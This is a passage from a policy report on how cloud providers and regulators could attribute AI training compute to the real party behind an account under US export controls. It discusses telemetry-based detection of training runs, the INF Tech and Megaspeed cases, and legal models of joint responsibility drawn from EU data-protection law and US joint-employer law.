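Records of consumption also have to be kept longer than records of capacity, because an inspector can recount HostCo's chips but cannot measure a training run again after it has ended. BIS's programme would have required companies to keep records for five years. Under the 2024 KYC proposal, a provider could discard a customer's identification records two years after the account closed. If LabCo fine-tuned a model that SubCo had trained three years earlier, the cloud provider might no longer be able to show who had rented the chips for the original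 run.

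## What a cloud provider can see and how real users are hidden

ResellCo can prove how many chip-hours SubCo and LabCo used because it billed them for every hour, but it has no such record of what the chips computed or who ordered LabCo's model. Tests based on direction, benefit or ownership depend on facts like these, some of which are much easier to prove than others.

Heim and colleagues sorted the data available to providers into five groups, drawing partly on interviews and privacy policies:

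| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, addresses, payment cards, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, number of hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| Individual servers | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
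| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

Providers therefore have better evidence about machines than about people. That suits a rule that only counts chips, but attribution depends on knowing who is behind the account.

Login records help a little, since a provider usually knows where a user connects from and the device's time zone and language setting. If most of SubCo's logins came from ParentCo's offices in China, that would suggest ParentCo's engineers were running the jobs. But a customer can disguise much of this information, and an employee on a business trip can innocently produce the same pattern. For the few customers that rent enough chips to train the largest models, Heim and colleagues suggest a more thorough check borrowed from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its owners.

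### Estimating the amount of computing

The simplest estimate comes from applying the European Commission's hardware formula to the bill. In 30 days, SubCo's 600 H100s can perform at most about 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, or twice that on 8-bit numbers. ResellCo can therefore rule out a training run of 10^25 operations that month without knowing anything about SubCo's software.

Measurements from the machines give a more precise figure. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, and the provider can measure how much data moves between a chip and its memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even good measurements set only an upper limit on the computing used for any one model, since they may include other work.

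Network traffic shows which machines are working together, because chips in the same training run constantly exchange results. Providers also measure the data entering and leaving a data centre, which may suggest that machines elsewhere took part in the job. If they did, the computation counted at that data centre is less than the job's total. To catch developers that split a training run among several providers, Heim and colleagues want each provider to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total amount of computation.

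### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to keep chips almost constantly busy, communicate in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A service that answers users' questions usually exchanges more data with it, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

The number format is a less reliable clue. Developers once tended to use more precise numbers for training a model than for running it, but they have also trained large models at low precision, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper suggests watching for repeated changes to the weights in a chip's memory and estimates that this method would take up to three years to develop.

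Providers could also ask large customers to declare what they are running. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider compare the declaration with its measurements and investigate further if the two disagree or the measurements are unclear. In one earlier study, software that classifies jobs automatically reached 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

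Newer studies have tested more hardware and tried to fool the classifier. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's standard management software can take every second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these readings contains code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. The classifier benefits from a physical difference that is hard to hide. After a model in training computes an answer, it works backwards to adjust its weights, and this backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one.

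They then disguised training in 20 ways, improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. To simulate a customer using a new disguise, they trained the classifier without one kind of disguise and then tested it on that kind. Average accuracy was still 95.2 percent for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier, but it fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest unfamiliar jobs.

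A provider can also detect training from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in the classifier's training data. The step that updates the weights was particularly easy to recognise. An inspector who suspects the data-centre operator might prefer this method, since the operator could tamper with software readings.

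These accuracy figures are less reassuring when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other jobs. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. It would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so about three out of four flagged jobs would not be training. A provider could use the flags to decide which customers to question, but it should not report every flagged job to the government.

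The tests were also small compared with commercial training, since Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once. They detected at least 99.6 percent of jobs that used several GPUs, which suggests that larger jobs may be easier to recognise. However, a cluster of 20,000 chips could behave differently.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may spend much of its training time generating answers, which looks like inference. A classifier that detected only training would also miss the extra computation that improves a finished model's answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this computation is sometimes comparable in cost to a small training run.

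Even a perfect classifier would make little difference in LabCo's case. ResellCo would learn that LabCo's 300 chips were training a model, which LabCo would probably admit anyway, but would still know nothing about ParentCo's order.

### Confidential computing and customer declarations

A provider usually cannot tell from its measurements how a customer designed its model or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues reject giving providers general access to customers' code and data to find out. Providers' contracts normally forbid such access unless the provider needs it to keep the machines working or the law requires it.

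Confidential computing may let a customer prove some of these facts without revealing the rest. Many recent processors, including the H100, have a protected area that the provider's software cannot read. The customer loads its program there, and the chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the running program. A regulator can check the signature and compare the program with one it has approved. If the program calculates a model's score on a safety test, the regulator can trust the result without seeing the model's weights.

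The same technique could prove which dataset a developer used or how much computing the training took. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven in commercial use, and researchers had explored it less for training than for testing finished models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes having the hardware authenticate readings about a job, so that a regulator could be more confident they came from the right chips.

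An attestation identifies a program, not the company that wanted it to run. LabCo could prove exactly how it trained its model without revealing ParentCo's involvement. The program could be written to release the weights only to the holder of a particular digital key, but someone would have to find out who held the key, and the holder could pass the weights on.

A signed declaration from LabCo could state the missing facts, including who will receive the weights and who pays, but its main value is legal. A false answer gives ResellCo grounds to close the account and is evidence that LabCo deliberately hid its client.

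### INF Tech and the chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Chinese start-up that was renting them in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the chain of companies. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health care, signed a contract to use them. According to the Journal's sources, Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the servers.

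One company therefore bought the chips and another used them, but INF Tech rented them in its own name rather than through another account holder, so the rental contract identified it. Only the record of the hardware sale looked like an ordinary Indonesian purchase.

Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly attended the negotiations, but their attendance does not show that the university used the chips. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. A stake of that size would be below the 50 percent ownership threshold, and it is not evidence of who used the machines in Jakarta.

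Lawyers considered the deal legal at the time, and none of Indosat, INF Tech or Fudan was on the Entity List. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers had to meet the same requirements. Critics worried about future use because the Chinese government could compel a private company to cooperate.

A similar deal would probably need a licence now, because the racks' computing power is almost seven times the remote access rule's threshold. BIS's new reading of its 2023 control might even cover the original sale if INF Tech was to use more than half of the data centre's computing power. The report that Aivres found the customer first would then be important evidence that the chips were "for" INF Tech from the start.

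### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, involves far more hardware. It also covers two suspicions that need different evidence: that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips remotely, and that some of the chips went to China.

A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company that Tom's Hardware says has state investors and works in gaming and cloud computing. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator. A higher figure of $13.3 billion, from internal documents reviewed by Reuters, is the value of contracts, not of chips delivered, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware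 Contracts*.

Company records link some of this business to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* reports that Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex as security for its obligations. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed person who said that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and that such prepayments are common in the industry.

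These records are good evidence that Alibaba had an economic interest in the capacity, but weaker evidence of who used it. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba was a major customer of Megaspeed's cloud service. However, Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the documents Reuters reviewed do not identify the end users or establish whether Chinese companies had remote access. Proof of use would have to come from account, login and job records.

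Shipping the chips to China without a US licence was unlawful, but renting them to Apex was not clearly so before the remote access rule. Speedmatrix could import AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, but since July 2025 companies have needed one to export high-performance American AI chips. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*, the Malaysian trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix an export permit and is checking whether any chips left the country anyway.

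Tom's Hardware reports that officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. A gap like that justifies an inspection, but the extra chips could be in storage or in a building Megaspeed had not disclosed.

In November 2026 Bloomberg found some restricted chips in China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes loan documents that listed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and a separate Blackwell server at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head. Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which would not identify the buyer. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the hardware.

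The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in Singapore a month later. Nvidia then put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after that. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

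On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. The listing is an administrative decision, not a court's finding that they broke the law. The government confirmed its criminal investigation that month without announcing charges against Megaspeed or its former head, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba told reporters that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, and plans to challenge the listing.

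### Evidence about the party behind the account

Having a company between the chips and their user is not suspicious in itself. Chinese technology companies have often leased overseas data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms, as the Financial Times found in an investigation described in Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. The useful evidence depends on the arrangement:

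| Arrangement | Most useful evidence | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Its customer list and login records | Whether the customer is working for someone else |
| Shell company | Owners, staff and source of money | Who uses the computing power |
| Spin-off | Remaining shares, shared managers, continuing contracts | Whether the former parent still gives orders |
| Work split among providers | A common payer, shared credentials, transfers of weights | How much each provider contributed to one model |
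| Contract developer | The order, payments and delivery terms | Who made the technical decisions |

Ownership records are the easiest to check, and they were enough to connect Apex to Alibaba. But they can point to the wrong country. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so an official who checked only where it was registered would miss its Chinese headquarters.

Payments can connect independent companies. LabCo's bank statements would show money arriving from ParentCo, but ParentCo might be buying translation software or investing in LabCo. An investigator would need the contract to know what the money was for. Payments that pass through several intermediaries are even harder to interpret. In a separate case, US prosecutors have described a "rotating cast" of brokers who allegedly helped divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia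 Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that officials suspect Alibaba was among the final customers.

Control of credentials is better evidence of who directs the work. If one team can log in to accounts held by three supposedly unrelated companies, and starts and stops the jobs on all three, a regulator has good reason to treat the accounts as one user's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* goes further and assumes a single party may be coordinating all of a cloud's customers. That is a sensible precaution when checking whether a country is keeping a treaty, but a regulator who assumed this in ordinary regulation would attribute the chips used by HostCo's unrelated customers to ParentCo without evidence.

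The destination of a model's weights is the best evidence of who gained the capability. A provider may see a large transfer leave its network, but not what the files contain or where they end up. Some data may not pass through the network. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government was still verifying that account when Fortune published its article.

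The strongest case against ParentCo would therefore combine records of its payments to LabCo with a contract promising ParentCo the weights. Neither the records nor the contract belongs to ResellCo or HostCo. A provider can ask for a declaration about them, but usually only an authority with the power to demand documents can check whether the declaration is true.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Wider monitoring could expose honest customers' secrets to a cloud provider that sells competing models. Even measurements that contain no code can reveal something about a job. Rahman and Tajdari mention an experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. One reading per second carries much less detail than 10 million, so a regulator that only needs to detect training should prefer the slower measurement if it is accurate enough.

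Heim and colleagues would limit the intrusion by letting the provider keep most measurements and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Spot checks could be enough for lower-risk customers. This approach protects privacy better than sending everything to the government, but it lets a private company decide which of its customers look suspicious. A customer should have a chance to explain an unusual result before losing access, especially since many alarms will be false.

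The known cases give little support for routine access to customers' code and data. INF Tech's name was on its contract, and company registers linked Apex to Alibaba. Reading the customers' code would not have made either fact clearer. Regulators would learn more and intrude less on privacy if they required large customers to disclose their owners, funders and clients, and sought login records or training files only when those answers did not fit the other evidence.

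## One responsible user or several

If LabCo discloses that it is training a model for ParentCo, a regulator still has to decide whether to hold one or both companies responsible for the 300 chips. Lawmakers can choose among three designs. Under sole responsibility, one party is the user and has every duty. Under joint responsibility, several parties are users and each is responsible for every duty. Under divided duties, each party is responsible only for the tasks of its role, such as checking customers or testing the model.

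A law can also attribute chips to one party and impose the duty on another, as the remote access rule does with ParentCo and HostCo.

### The case for a single user

When only one company counts as the user, it cannot blame another for neglecting the user's duties. If LabCo alone must test the model, it cannot excuse a failure to test by saying it expected ParentCo to do so. Officials also know whom to call, and they receive one report of each training run instead of three or four that may disagree.

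Sole responsibility also gives the user the strongest reason to be careful. Suppose a $600,000 safety test would prevent an expected $1 million of harm. LabCo would run the test if it had to pay for all the harm. If LabCo and ParentCo each had to pay half, the test would save each company only $500,000, so neither would pay for it alone. They could agree to split the cost, but LabCo would have to trust ParentCo to pay its share.

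All this depends on choosing a party that the law can reach and that has enough to lose. If ParentCo is the sole user and has no staff or assets outside China, nobody the law can reach has a duty. If LabCo is the sole user but owns only $2 million of assets, a $20 million penalty deters it no more than a $2 million one. LabCo would go bankrupt, and ParentCo could keep the model and order the next one from another laboratory.

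Joint responsibility closes these gaps as long as one of the two companies can pay. If neither can, lawmakers may be tempted to make HostCo jointly responsible too. A court might then find HostCo 5 percent to blame for $10 million of harm and still make it pay the full amount. HostCo would have good reason to refuse to serve any laboratory that worked for outside clients.

### Joint controllers in European data protection

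Under European data-protection law, several parties can share the role of controller by deciding together why and how to process personal data. The law limits their joint responsibility by dividing the activity into stages.

Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors (Yakovleva, *Court of Justice of the European Union*, 2018). Neither company told them. Wirtschaftsakademie could ask for figures on visitors' ages, occupations and purchases, according to the press release of the EU's Court of Justice (quoted in IPPT, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*, 2018). In June 2018 the Court held that Wirtschaftsakademie was a joint controller with Facebook because it had helped to decide what the statistics covered. Using Facebook's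 platform did not excuse the company from its own obligations.

A year later, in *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice explained where such responsibility ends. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. Whenever someone opened the site, their browser sent personal data to Facebook, even if they had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. The shop did not see the data and could not influence what Facebook did with them.

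The Court found the shop jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook. The shop had added the button knowing what it did, and both companies gained commercially, the shop through publicity and Facebook through data. The shop was not a controller of anything Facebook did with the data afterwards. Because opening the shop's website triggered the transfer, the shop had to inform visitors and obtain any necessary consent, but only for the collection and the transfer.

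The same reasoning would divide the work on ParentCo's model as follows:

| Stage | LabCo | ParentCo |
|---|---|---|
| LabCo trains a base model before it receives the order | Responsible | Not responsible |
| LabCo trains the model further to ParentCo's order | Jointly responsible | Jointly responsible |
| ParentCo adapts and uses the finished model | Not responsible | Responsible |

The middle row is the least certain if ParentCo specifies only a test score. The European Data Protection Board accepts that two parties can be joint controllers by making separate but complementary decisions, if the processing would be impossible without both. The ordered training fits that description, because ParentCo supplies the purpose and LabCo the method. But the Board also requires each party to help decide both the purposes and the means, and ParentCo could argue that it left the means entirely to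 LabCo. A regulator could answer that the clothing shop was a joint controller even though it only chose a ready-made tool.

HostCo would normally not appear in the table because it has no purpose of its own for the model. Its case for being left out would be weaker if its contract let it reuse customers' models or data. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court treated an online marketplace as a joint controller with the user who had posted an advertisement. Mondaq lists the marketplace's broad rights to use its users' content commercially among the reasons for that ruling.

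The Court stressed in both Facebook cases that joint responsibility need not be equal. However, under the General Data Protection Regulation, an injured person can generally claim the full amount from any of the joint controllers, according to Mondaq's *CJEU*.

Dividing responsibility by stage works less well for AI models than for personal data. The shop's role ended once the data reached Facebook, but a model's weights carry the effects of every earlier stage. If ParentCo's finished model helps someone build a weapon, the cause might be LabCo's choice of training data a year earlier. A stage-based rule would therefore need to require LabCo to hand over its training records and test results with the weights.

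Joint controllers must also agree on who will perform which duties and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they use. PPC Land (2026) reports that a German court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether they must publish it online or may supply it on request. A similar duty for AI training would reveal ParentCo's involvement, but publishing the agreement would also show LabCo's competitors who its clients are, which filing it with the regulator instead would avoid.

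### Joint employers and unused powers

US labour law has a long-running dispute over whether a company is responsible for control it could exercise but never does. A company that uses another firm's workers can be their joint employer, and may then have to bargain with their union.

Mondaq's *Labor Policy Pendulum Swings Again* (2026) traces changes in the US test for joint employment. In *Browning-Ferris* (2015), the National Labor Relations Board held that an unused right to control workers could support a finding of joint employment. The Board narrowed the test in 2020. Under its 2023 rule, a company's authority over workers would have been sufficient even if unused, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Issues Final Joint-Employer Rule Returning to 2020 Standard* (2026). A federal court in Texas struck down that rule in March 2024, before it took effect.

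The National Labor Relations Board's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) contains the current rule, which restores the 2020 wording. A joint employer must "possess and exercise" substantial direct and immediate control over at least one of eight matters, including pay, hiring and supervision. An unused contractual right to control these matters counts only if it reinforces other evidence of direct control. The party alleging joint employment must prove it. A union's challenge to the 2020 rule was still pending in a federal appeals court in March 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the rule.

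The Board treats a client as supervising another firm's workers if it tells them how to do their work, but not if it only tells them what to do. A client can also set a deadline, or reimburse the contractor's costs and pay a fee on top, without becoming a joint employer.

By analogy, ParentCo would be responsible for LabCo's training run if its engineers regularly told LabCo's staff how to change the run, but not if it asked only for a certain test score within six months. A contractual right to give such instructions would do little to make ParentCo responsible if it never used that right.

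This result would work poorly for export controls, because ParentCo could get the capability whenever it wanted by using its right to collect the model's weights. A client's unused right to set workers' hours, by contrast, has not yet affected anyone's working day.

The best argument for requiring actual control is that commercial contracts contain many protective clauses that nobody expects to use. The right to inspect a laboratory's accounts should not make a client responsible for the laboratory's training runs. Lawmakers could address this by counting an unused right only if it covers the data, the model's design or the weights.

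The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) has proposed a middle position for wage and leave laws, under which control a company has but does not use would still count, but less than control it exercises. The White House was reviewing the final version in November, according to Littler's *Policy Week In Review* (2026).

Foley's *“Joint” at the Hip?* explains that the duties of joint employers depend on the statute. Under federal wage law, each can be liable for all the unpaid wages, and a worker's hours for both may count together toward overtime. Someone who works 25 hours a week for each could therefore be owed ten hours of overtime, since the usual threshold is 40 hours. BIS similarly adds SubCo's and LabCo's chips together. Family-leave law instead divides tasks, such as giving notices and restoring a worker's job, between a primary and a secondary employer. Lawmakers could likewise treat LabCo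 and ParentCo as joint users with different duties.

### Roles in the BIS data-centre authorisations

BIS came close to a system of divided duties in its programme for approved data centres, which could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its physical and digital security, and accept inspections by US officials. Its government also had to give assurances about safe use. Once approved, the data centre would report twice a year on how customers used its computing power.

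In January 2025 BIS split the programme into a universal authorisation, for companies building in many countries, and a national one, for specified places. According to Mondaq (2025), BIS wanted to reflect that different companies may own the data centre, guard the building, own the chips, run the digital security and use the computing power. In the test case, HostCo has the building, guards and chips. ResellCo might manage passwords and keep customers' accounts separate, while SubCo and LabCo use the machines.

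The January 2025 rule recognised these roles but authorised a single company, which would have needed contracts with the others to meet the authorisation's conditions. This gave BIS one company to hold to account, even though several shared the work. BIS later abandoned the rule, so there is little evidence of how well this would have worked.

### Duties for LabCo's training run

A law that divided duties by role could allocate them like this in the test case:

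| Task | Who does it | Who acts if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the account holder and its owners | ResellCo | HostCo, by closing ResellCo's account |
| Name the client that ordered the model | LabCo | ResellCo, by refusing service without an answer |
| Report the training run | LabCo | ResellCo, by reporting the chip-hours |
| Test the model | LabCo before delivery, ParentCo after any major change | The regulator, by ordering an outside test |
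| Stop an unlawful run | LabCo | ResellCo, then HostCo |
| Stop unlawful use of the finished model | ParentCo | LabCo, but only if it has kept the weights |

LabCo should report the run because it knows how efficiently it used the chips. ResellCo could report the chip-hours under the same reference number, so officials could compare the two reports without counting the run twice. In 30 days, LabCo's 300 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^23 operations at 40 percent of maximum speed. If LabCo reported half that amount, officials could ask how the chips were used for the rest of the time.

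The order in which the companies act to stop a run matters because some would disrupt more unrelated work than others. LabCo can end a single job. ResellCo can close LabCo's account, which would also stop LabCo's lawful work. If HostCo can only disconnect everything it rents to ResellCo, it would also shut off 300 chips rented by unrelated customers. HostCo should therefore act last, though a deadline of hours rather than weeks would keep LabCo from finishing the run in the meantime.

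The main danger of dividing duties is that every company could do its task and still leave a gap. ResellCo could identify LabCo correctly, LabCo could test the model thoroughly, and ParentCo could still receive a model that the law meant to keep from it. Before training starts, somebody must check whether the client is allowed to receive the model. LabCo is the natural choice because it negotiates with the client.

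LabCo could still lie, so it would be sensible to also make any company that knowingly hides the client responsible for the whole arrangement, including duties that would otherwise fall to others. Honest providers would keep their limited duties.

The designs differ most when one of the two companies cannot be made to answer:

| Design | ParentCo is out of reach | LabCo has no money |
|---|---|---|
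| ParentCo is the sole user | Nobody within reach has a duty | ParentCo has every duty |
| LabCo is the sole user | LabCo has every duty | Penalties have little effect, and ParentCo keeps the model |
| LabCo and ParentCo are jointly responsible | LabCo answers for everything | ParentCo answers for everything |
| Each company has its own duties | LabCo, ResellCo and HostCo can still stop the run | ResellCo and HostCo can stop the run, but may not owe compensation |

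### Comparing the designs in practice

Regulators could find reporting gaps by comparing providers' bills with developers' reports. If providers billed for 50 rentals large enough for a reportable training run and developers reported 40 runs, regulators would have 10 rentals to investigate. Customers might have used some of those rentals to answer users' questions instead of training a model.

Duplicate reports are easy to count once each run has a reference number. Duplicates can be useful, since two reports that disagree may reveal an error or a lie. The waste to measure is the staff time spent on duplicates that add nothing.

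Refused customers are harder to study because they rarely appear in official records. Providers could log every large applicant they turn away, and an independent reviewer could check a sample to see how many of those applicants were lawful. Regulators could also send test applicants, some acting for a hidden client, to providers working under different rules.

Suppose providers review two equal groups of 1,000 applications. Under sole responsibility, they miss 20 hidden clients and refuse 5 lawful customers. Under joint responsibility, they miss 5 hidden clients and refuse 60 lawful customers. Providers under joint responsibility therefore catch 15 more hidden clients but wrongly refuse 55 more customers. Joint responsibility is the better design only if missing a hidden client does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as refusing a lawful customer.

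The remote access rule could eventually supply some real figures, but it is only weeks old. Refusals in its first months may be unusually high because some existing data centres may drop Chinese customers rather than wait for a licence.
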